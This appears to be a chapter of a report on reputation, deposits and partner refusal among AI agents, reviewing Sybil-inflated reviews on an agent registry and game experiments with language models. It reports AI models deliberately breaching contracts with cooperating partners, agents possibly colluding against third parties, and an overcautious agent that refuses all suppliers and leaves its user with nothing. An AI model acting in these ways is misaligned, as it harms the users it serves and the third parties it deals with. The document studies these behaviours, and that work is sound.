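A stake can deter both kinds of agent. The agent deposits a share of its volume and loses the deposit if it cheats. The next table shows the value of each choice if tying up the money costs the agent 3 percent of the stake each round.

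| Stake, as a share of volume | $3,000 agent: honest work | $3,000 agent: betrayal | $8,000 agent: honest work | $8,000 agent: betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $1,654 | $4,800 | $5,154 |
| 10% | $1,710 | $1,351 | $4,560 | $4,351 |
| 20% | $1,620 | $1,049 | $4,320 | $3,549 |

A stake of 10 percent is enough to deter the larger agent from cheating. At 20 percent, the larger agent also loses more by cheating than the smaller one does, so reputation now helps deter cheating. Deterring an agent that plans to disappear takes a stake of more than about 14 percent.

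Stakes cost honest agents money. A 10 percent stake reduces the value of the larger agent's honest business by $240. Gatta and colleagues also prove that honest agents work less hard as the stake rises, because each extra customer brings in less profit. They suggest paying interest on stakes, or accepting stakes in assets that have few other uses. Their model also assumes that somebody can tell a betrayal from an honest failure and seize the deposit, which is often the hardest part of a dispute.

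The worked example may understate the appeal of whitewashing because the new identity stays small. An agent that can rebuild its reputation quickly loses less by abandoning the old one. Even so, starting over can be a heavier penalty than a bad review. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, agents that could keep part of their old record after cheating generally had reason to cheat in more situations than agents that had to start from nothing.

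### A public registry of AI agents

Reputation can discipline an agent only if ratings reflect what the agent has done. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can review it. The registry opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

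| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

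Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders, so the number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many a buyer could hire. Placeholders aren't fraud in themselves, since people may reserve a name before they have anything to sell, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users.

The reviews are a more serious problem, because the ban on reviewing one's own agent applies only to the owner's and operators' accounts. An owner can send a little money to a new account and write the review from there. To find such reviews, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer and flagged groups with a common source. A common source doesn't prove collusion, because unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and reusing the same labels, which looks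 much more like automation than independent customers.

One maximum rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base, submitting that rating cost about a quarter of a cent, and the median agent there had received 259 times as much in payments, or 70 cents. The registry also didn't limit scores to a sensible range. Its most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review with a score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

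For agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged ones typically raised the agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A Sybil attack can therefore hurt an honest rival as well as help a cheat. Xiong and colleagues did not establish how much money, if any, buyers lost because of the reviews.

The registry's specification warns that averaging all reviews invites Sybil attacks, and it leaves the filtering to others. Filtering only helps if some reviews are genuine, but at least 98.7 percent of the reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

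### What the remedies give up

A market can make identities harder to replace, or it can limit what someone can gain with a new one. Both approaches somewhat disadvantage honest newcomers, as expected from Friedman and Resnick's result.

The most direct remedy is to tie each agent to somebody who is responsible for it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and its public identity. Without the link to the code, an owner could earn a good reputation with a careful program and then replace that program with a dishonest one. Owners give up some privacy under this scheme, and somebody has to check the claims. Checking them is difficult on the open internet, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe as having no central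 governing authority. They list agent identity standards among the remaining gaps.

Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An issuer gives each person a single certificate for each area of activity, such as all the support groups for one illness. Standard encryption can keep the certificate from being linked to the person's real name. Someone who cheats can't get a second certificate, so the group no longer needs to treat newcomers worse than established members. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the responsible person or company, since an owner can copy a program at will. The scheme requires everyone to trust the issuer to give each person only one certificate, and a person whom the group condemns by mistake can't start again.

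An entry fee is simpler, and it lets veterans trust newcomers from the beginning. A fee paid in money isn't wasted, because somebody else receives it, whereas a deliberately slow registration process wastes time. But a fee keeps out people who would gain only a little by joining. In the earlier example, a beginner with $100 of business a round could expect to earn $60 in all, so would not pay $500 to enter.

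Another approach is to accept that some strangers will cheat and to limit how much they can take. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents who trust one another, and only up to the trust still available along the chain. The payment reserves the trust it uses. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases that trust and adds direct trust between buyer and seller. If the buyer complains, the system removes that trust permanently.

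Suppose honest agents have extended $10 of trust to each of two dishonest ones. The dishonest agents can create thousands of fake identities (Sybils) and declare unlimited trust in each other, but every payment from an honest buyer must pass through one of the two $10 links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at that moment. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the limit.

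AgentValve's chains of trust start from a set of founding agents that everyone assumes to be honest. A new seller buys its first trust from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A cheat who pays $10 for $10 of trust and then steals $10 gains nothing. Honest sellers pay the same fee, and at first they can accept only small orders.

A patient cheat can still do good work until buyers trust it with more, and then steal up to the new limit. AgentValve caps the loss but doesn't remove the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe. AgentValve is also expensive for small purchases, since approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents.

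*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds ratings from payments that buyers have already made, so it needs no new fees or deposits. Suppose a baker wants a new miller. She finds other bakers who buy from the same yeast merchant and sees which millers they pay. A dishonest miller can invent bakers who pay him, and he loses only the transaction fees because the money comes back to him. But the invented bakers don't affect his rating unless they also buy from the yeast merchant, and that money doesn't come back. Ramji and colleagues prove that his rating can't exceed what his invented bakers have spent with merchants he doesn't control, however many bakers he invents.

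The researchers tested Anduin on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that software had made for online services. For 813 buyers who later tried a new provider, the best version of Anduin ranked that provider first about 23 percent of the time. Counting the customers that a buyer and a provider had in common did equally well. But a cheat could reach first place with all 813 buyers for $358 under simple counting. Under Anduin, this would cost $8,259, or 20 percent of everything those buyers had spent.

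The protection is weaker against less ambitious cheats. A cheat could get into every buyer's top 25, out of an average of 381 candidates, for only $554. Payments are also an imperfect sign of quality, because a single payment may come from a disappointed customer, and about half of all pairs of buyers and providers had dealt with each other only once. The proof covers only providers that have never served an honest customer, so it doesn't apply to one that earns its rating and then turns dishonest.

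Anduin gives new buyers no ratings because they have no payments to base them on, and a new provider has no rating until a suitable customer tries it. A defector who returns under a new identity also starts without a rating and so loses business, as every newcomer does. When several agents share one account, their records get mixed together.

### The case for open entry

All these drawbacks are harder to justify because some honest people also want to hide who they are. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity, because members fear that people they know will learn of their illness. Whistleblowers and political dissidents have similar reasons for wanting anonymity. Many people who play chess online simply prefer not to use their own names.

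A pseudonym can also carry a reputation that its owner wants to protect. *Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) shows that even unsecured lending is generally possible when lenders can see a pseudonym's full history but not who is behind it. A borrower who defaults can take another name, but loses the old one's reputation. Sellers on the auction site eBay could re-register under a new email address, yet they worked hard to keep their records clean. After one mix-up, a seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

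Being able to change names also protects people from a group's mistakes. Sumhun ben Da'ud, the Maghribi trader whose creditors denounced him because his correspondent had failed to pay them, could have started again under a new name if his trade had allowed it. A permanent identifier would have kept the false accusation attached to him. Where sellers must be on an approved list, they depend on the judgement of whoever keeps it, and on that person having time to examine them.

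Open entry makes most sense when each deal is small. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, far less than it would cost to verify a seller or settle a dispute. A buyer who loses a cent can switch to another seller. The ERC-8004 specification recommends customer reviews for low-stakes tasks and stronger checks, such as validators who risk their own stake, as more money is involved. Someone entrusting an agent with $8,000 has good reason to ask for a deposit or the name of a person she could sue.

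## Whether refusing to deal protects cooperative AI agents

An AI agent that orders flour for a bakery can turn a supplier down, leave one after a bad delivery, or warn other buyers, just as a human baker can. These options protect the agent only if it notices that a partner is cheating and stops cooperating. Some language models do this promptly, while others keep cooperating after it can no longer benefit anyone.

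### Models that keep paying

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested models from five companies in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, the disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know.

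In some games the model's five partners were scripts that never contributed. One player can give at most 40 units, so these groups always missed the target of 120. The model did not know that its partners were scripts, so it had some reason to contribute early to see whether they would follow. But after six or seven rounds, the group could not have reached the target even if everyone had given the maximum from then on.

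| Model | Units given while the target was still possible | Units given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

With four rounds left, a player could still waste up to 16 units. Qwen3-235B wasted about three quarters of that, and Grok 4.20 wasted a little less. Qwen3-235B gave a total of about 30 units to partners who gave nothing, compared with about 18 when it played with copies of itself.

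The prompt may have encouraged this, since it described the pool as a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target, and did not specify the model's own goal. Huynh and colleagues tried other prompts in games between copies of the same model. When there was no risk of a catastrophe, so that every contribution was wasted, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 units under a neutrally worded prompt and 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 19.9 units to 1.4, but Grok 4.20 still gave 36.7. The researchers did not try the selfish prompt with the scripted partners, so we don't know whether it would have protected Qwen3-235B there.

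Smaller open models show a similar split. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five of them play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against "extortioners" like those in Hilbe's experiment with people. An extortioner sometimes cooperates, so it is a milder opponent than one that never does. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its partner exploited it than after both cooperated. Gemma 3 12B cooperated 14 points less often after being exploited, and three reasoning models 49 points less on average. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got better at telling generous partners from extortionate ones when reminded that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, but the reminder did not help Llama.

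In those two experiments, the models could stop cooperating but could not leave. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let small models cut links with each other. Eight agents, two on each of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Between rounds, agents could drop a neighbour or add one after seeing that agent's last move.

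Phi-3 cooperated only about a third of the time, while Mistral cooperated at least 94 percent of the time. Agents could shut out defectors, but they hardly did so in one of the three starting networks, where they settled at an average of 6.5 neighbours out of a possible 7. That is 26 of the 28 possible links, so on average at most two links between the Phi-3 agents and the others can have been missing.

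Newer models defended themselves better in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), where they acted as customers and suppliers under a contract. When a partner defected immediately, they defected too in 89.5 to 100 percent of the relevant games. Claude Opus 5 was slower to respond than the others, and as a supplier it lost 19.6 points of utility before it stopped dealing. But these models were not cooperative agents, since they also breached contracts with partners who were cooperating. In a preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, about 94 percent of the customers' breaches were deliberate.

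### Models that defect on strangers

Recent models are just as uncooperative when they meet a partner only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was told to maximise its own points in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a lower price than the other. All the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with or without reasoning.

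*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same result for a one-off prisoner's dilemma, again with GPT-4o as the exception. In that study, however, most models switched from defecting to cooperating when the prompt described the partner as similar enough to them, at a similarity score of between 60 and 80 percent. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that it mattered little whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. A defector who could supply a false score might therefore get cooperation from a model that would otherwise have defected.

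Models also differ in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven companies played 38 games. Their tendency to cooperate varied 48-fold, and the best predictor of a model's tendency was the company that made it, though successive models from the same company sometimes differed greatly. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, some models cooperated to the end, some defected only in the last round, and some defected from the start.

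The conflicting results on exploitability probably reflect differences in models, games and prompts. Huynh and colleagues gave no goal in their main prompt and stressed the group's target, while Tewolde and colleagues asked for the highest personal score. A developer could make an agent safe from exploitation by telling it to look after itself, but in the one-off prisoner's dilemma two such agents earn 1 point each instead of the 2 they would earn by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with good partners and avoids bad ones would do better than either an exploitable agent or a self-interested one, if it could tell good partners from bad.

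### Programs that learn whom to deal with

Researchers have tested whether simple learning programs can discover this by themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, records the reward each one brings in each situation, and gradually favours those that have brought the most. Programs that learn this way end up defecting when they are randomly matched to play prisoner's dilemmas.

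In 2020, Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi let such programs choose their partners after seeing everyone's most recent move, and the programs learned to cooperate. In 2024, Chin-wing Leung and Paolo Turrini allowed programs only to leave a partner for a random new one, whose last move they still knew. Most learned to play tit-for-tat and to use out-for-tat when deciding whether to stay or leave.

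Both experiments assumed that somebody publishes every agent's last move. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In each round, every program picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

| What a program knows about others | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
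|---|---|
| Their last move against itself, learning only from partners it picked | Below 20% |
| The same, learning also from partners who picked it | Above 40% |
| The same, plus what it saw as a random witness to other games | Above 90% |

The last row describes a population of 30 with one witness to each game. Each program witnessed about one game a round, which showed it the latest moves of two other programs. In a population of 50, cooperation fell to about 85 percent, and adding a second witness to each game raised it back above 90 percent.

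Direct experience failed here, although out-for-tat, which relies on it alone, can sustain cooperation among strangers. This is probably because programs in this model could not refuse a partner that picked them. Defectors learned to recognise unconditional cooperators and chose them repeatedly. A cooperator could pick a different partner for its own game, but it could not stop the defector from picking it. Partner choice can therefore help defectors find cooperators to exploit when cooperators cannot refuse them.

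Programs that relied on direct experience also tended to stay with partners they knew, picking an average of 1.5 different partners in each run of rounds. With a witness at each game, they picked about 4.3. Tit-for-tat became the most common rule, so even in this population partner choice worked alongside retaliation.

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied 20 programs that had no information about a new partner, though either side could leave after any round. The programs played 20 rounds at a time. A player who exploited a cooperator scored 5, and two cooperators scored 3 each.

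Within 100 runs, the programs learned to defect against new partners. Most then learned to stay with their partners, because leaving would only bring them another stranger who defected. Next they learned to leave partners who defected after the first round, and then to cooperate in those later rounds themselves. Nobody had programmed in the opening defection, which corresponds to the hazing period in the theory. After five million runs, about 75 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation. The opening defection alone would limit that figure to 95 percent.

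When Russell and colleagues let programs use separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, most programs defected twice before cooperating, and cooperation reached only about 60 percent. They suggest that the greater variety of rules and the frequent switching made it harder for programs to learn which behaviour worked best in the long run.

These results show that selfish learners can discover out-for-tat and hazing, but not that a language model will use either strategy. A business cannot let its purchasing agent make millions of bad deals while it learns, so the developer would have to train the agent in simulation or write the strategy into its instructions.

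### Reputations and gossip among language models

Language models can also exchange information in ordinary sentences. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, a system that uses this ability. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It may pass its opinion on to other agents, which can then cut links with agents they have never met. It also decides whether to keep or cut its own link with the partner.

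Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet, a reputation system for AI agents, in a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. The system sustained cooperation that otherwise collapsed. Agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut off exploitative ones. Removing any part of the system reduced cooperation.

The agents preferred to share praise, whereas the human participants in Feinberg and colleagues' study mostly sent warnings about selfish players. Praise helps an agent find a good partner, but the agent can't tell a defector whom nobody mentions from an honest newcomer.

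Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied agents that cannot retaliate directly. In their main game, a donor can give up *c* to give a recipient *b*, and the two never meet again. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones. They prove that selfish players will always refuse to give without such messages, but can sustain cooperation with them if they value the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this threshold is one third, the same as for retaliation between two players who meet repeatedly.

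In tests of the gossip system ALIGN with eight language models instructed to pursue their own interests, gossip increased cooperation, and the agents identified and shut out defectors who joined later. Some lies and silences did little harm because agents could compare several reports with their own experience. Reasoning models cooperated when it served their interests, while chat models often cooperated even when it did not.

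Tewolde and colleagues found much less benefit from reputation. They scored each arrangement on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. They also simulated what would happen if people kept switching to the models that earned most.

| Arrangement | Average score, all models equally common | Score after the best earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-off games | 0.072 | 0.021 |
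| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.321 | – |
| New partners, with their record and their past partners' records | 0.227 | – |
| A mediator who can play for the agents | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except one-off games can support full cooperation. Tewolde suggests that models understand some of them more easily. A contract lists the payoff for each action, but an agent reading a record must work out what it implies about the partner's next move. Agents did worse with longer records, perhaps because the extra information was clutter. They also had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. Tewolde warns that other versions of the same arrangements might rank differently.

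Some of the models' choices support this explanation. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as one would expect. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation was worth little.

These scores are weak evidence about refusal, because the computer assigned new partners at random and agents had to play with them. An agent that met a known defector could protect itself only by defecting, which then went on its own record. In the version with short records, later partners could not see that it had defected against a known defector. Declining the game would have kept that defection off its record. This may be one reason RepuNet, which lets agents cut links, gave more encouraging results, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

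### Whether people choose the generous bot

An honest agent also needs partners who choose it. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people and bots that used GPT-4o. In each round, a "selector" could keep 10 points or entrust them to one of two candidates. The experimenters tripled entrusted points to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question.

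In the first experiment, selectors did not know which candidates were bots. The bots returned more points than the humans on average (19.1 versus 11.4) and kept their promises more reliably. Selectors still chose a human 45 percent of the time and a bot 41 percent, and kept their points the rest of the time.

Selectors could have done better by choosing whoever wrote the longer reply. The bots wrote messages of about 120 characters and the humans about 48, so this rule would have found a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that had one. Instead, selectors gave humans the credit for the bots' generosity. They made the most profitable choice 57 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in groups without bots.

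Generosity was therefore a poor strategy for an unidentified bot. A chosen bot kept about 10.9 points and a chosen human about 18.6, so selectors would have needed to choose bots 1.7 times as often as humans for both to earn the same.

When labels showed who was a bot, selectors avoided bots at first. They came to prefer bots as they learned how each type behaved, and a longer experiment broadly confirmed this. Disclosure initially hurt honest bots but let them build a good reputation as a group.

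A group's good reputation can also be exploited. The bots received only a brief explanation of the rules, with no advice on strategy. But an owner could instruct a bot to keep everything, and selectors who had learned to trust bots in general would lose their points. Once owners give their agents different instructions, a selector needs information about the particular agent beyond the fact that it is a bot.

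### A rule for refusing

Whether an agent should deal depends on what it could gain and lose as well as on how trustworthy the partner seems. Let *q* be the chance that the partner will act in good faith, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. A single deal is worth making when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or

*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

With the payoffs used for the baker and the miller, *G* is 2 and *L* is 1, so the agent should deal when the chance of good faith exceeds one third. If a bad delivery would ruin a week's bread, raising *L* to 10, the chance must exceed five sixths. The same supplier can therefore be acceptable for an ordinary order but too risky for a large one.

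An agent that expects to deal repeatedly with a partner can accept worse odds that the partner is honest, as long as it leaves after the first breach. The table shows how high *q* must be when δ = 0.8, which means an average of five deals with an honest partner.

| Policy | *q* needed if a breach loses 1 | *q* needed if a breach loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One deal only | 33% | 83% |
| Repeated deals, leaving after a breach | 9% | 50% |
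| The same, with a first deal a tenth of the size | 1% | 11% |

A small first deal serves the same purpose as a hazing period but wastes less, because the agent gains from the deal itself. Suppose only 30 percent of suppliers are honest and a breach on a full-size order loses the agent 10. The agent should refuse to start with a full-size order, but a trial order that risks 1 is worth placing because, if the supplier passes, the agent can expect to gain another 8 from later orders.

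That calculation assumes that dishonest partners cheat at the first opportunity. If they all behave well in the trial and wait for the larger order, the 11 percent in the table rises to 49 percent, and the trial makes almost no difference. The agent can respond by increasing its orders gradually.

For example, the agent could risk 1 at first and afterwards never risk more than 1 plus its profits from the same supplier, so its total loss could never exceed 1. But if each success earns a fifth of the amount at risk, orders grow by only 20 percent at a time, and the agent needs 13 successful deals before it can risk 10. With δ = 0.8, only about one honest partnership in 18 lasts that long, so an agent with complete protection from patient cheats would lose most of the benefit of finding an honest supplier.

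Leaving after every breach is also too strict if honest suppliers make mistakes. Suppose that honest suppliers fail in 5 percent of deals and cheats fail in half of theirs. If an agent was 90 percent confident that a supplier was honest and the supplier then fails, its confidence should fall to about 47 percent, which is too low for a large order but high enough for another trial.

If cheats fail as often in small deals as in large ones, one successful trial raises the agent's confidence that the supplier is honest to 63 percent, a second to 76 percent and a third to 86 percent. That is above five sixths, so the agent can resume full-size orders. If the first trial fails, confidence drops to about 8 percent and the agent should look elsewhere. These trials let an honest supplier regain the agent's business without requiring the agent to overlook the breach.

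### Honest newcomers

An agent that follows the rule will turn away many honest strangers. If 70 percent of new suppliers are honest and a breach would lose the agent 10, an agent that needs only one delivery should refuse every new supplier. Seven in ten of the suppliers it refuses would have been honest, although each refusal was right given what the agent knew at the time.

A buyer who needs only one delivery has no reason to offer a trial order. If 70 percent of suppliers are honest, and a trial gains 0.2 with an honest supplier and loses 1 with a dishonest one, it is worth −0.16 on average. Only later buyers would benefit from the information. If all buyers are in this position, honest newcomers never get a first order that would show they are honest.

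The newcomer can break the deadlock by offering a deposit that the buyer keeps after a breach. A deposit of a little over 5.3 reduces the buyer's possible loss to less than 4.7, which makes the full-size order worthwhile at 70 percent. However, not every honest newcomer will have the money.

The agent's estimate of *q* may also be wrong. An agent that trusts too easily finds out when a supplier cheats it, but one that is too suspicious doesn't see how the deals it refused would have gone. After every round, Jiang and colleagues' selectors saw what both candidates had decided to return, which helped them correct their mistake about labelled bots. In a real market, a buyer rarely learns what a rejected supplier would have done. A developer could have the agent check its judgement by placing small orders with a random sample of the suppliers it would otherwise refuse, and accept the resulting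 losses. Public ratings alone would not be a reliable check, since one party can write many of them under false names.

### What the user loses

If an agent that buys flour for a bakery refuses every supplier, no supplier will ever cheat it, but the bakery will have nothing to sell. A test that counts only how often an agent is cheated would give this agent a perfect score, so developers also need to count the good deals it turned down.

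The rule so far assumes that refusing costs nothing. If going without the delivery would cost the user *K*, the agent should deal when

*q* > (*L* − *K*)/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 2, *L* = 10 and *K* = 4, the required chance of good faith falls from 83 percent to 50 percent. If another reliable supplier can deliver the same day, *K* is close to 0 and the agent can require a chance close to 83 percent.

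The user may be the only one who knows *K*. Whether a baker can wait, for example, depends on whether there is a spare sack in the cellar and whether a wedding cake is due tomorrow. For small orders, the agent can follow a standing instruction, since asking each time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. For a large order, it should tell the user why the supplier looks doubtful and let the user decide.

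### Partners nobody can replace

When *K* reaches *L*, going without is at least as bad as being cheated, so the required *q* falls to zero and, under the rule, the agent should deal with anyone. This applies to the baker whose town has one mill, and to any agent whose user depends on a single platform, landlord or licensing office. Other buyers who depend on the same partner would also lose too much by joining a refusal.

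Such an agent has to change the terms of the deal. It can pay in instalments, withhold further payment after a breach, or ask for a contract that makes cheating unprofitable. Contracts produced the highest average score in CoopEval, but the game made every agreed payment automatically. The models in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* could breach their contracts, and often did. One Claude Opus 5 supplier deliberately stopped complying once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. A contract protects an agent only if someone can enforce it or if both sides gain enough at each stage to continue.

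A cooperative agent can also accept bad terms. In CoopEval's tests with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.557, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than players earn when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. An agent with no alternative supplier still needs to set the lowest offer it will accept, and may need a person to negotiate for it.

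### When agents refuse together

Agents can share warnings with thousands of others in seconds, which makes ostracism faster and mistakes more damaging. They could also make the same mistake without communicating. If 60 percent of a town's buyers use the same model with similar instructions, one flaw in its judgement could drive away 60 percent of an honest miller's customers. He would have trouble appealing because no group had met to condemn him. Buyers can reduce this risk by using different models or having agents check records independently.

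Deliberate joint refusals are also a problem because, as Tewolde warns, agents may cooperate with each other at the expense of third parties. For example, the established millers' agents might tell carters that they will hire nobody who also carries for a new, cheaper mill. The threat is the same as in the Maghribi traders' reported boycotts, but the new miller has cheated no one. Better cooperation among the agents would make the boycott more effective and the town's bread more expensive.

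The refusal rule helps somewhat to distinguish protection from collusion. An agent following it may refuse a partner because the deal looks bad for its own user, given the chance of a breach and the size of the loss. An honest carter offering a good price passes that test no matter who else he works for, so an agent that turns him away must be following some other rule, such as an agreement with competitors.

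Agents can therefore share evidence of what a partner did, including his reply, without agreeing on how to respond. Each then applies its own user's figures, so a buyer with little at stake may give an accused supplier a trial order while a buyer with more to lose refuses. This weakens ostracism somewhat, because a cheat will still find some customers, but it also gives a wrongly accused supplier a way to recover. A user or regulator who keeps the agents' estimates of *q*, *G*, *L* and *K* can look for refusals they do not explain.
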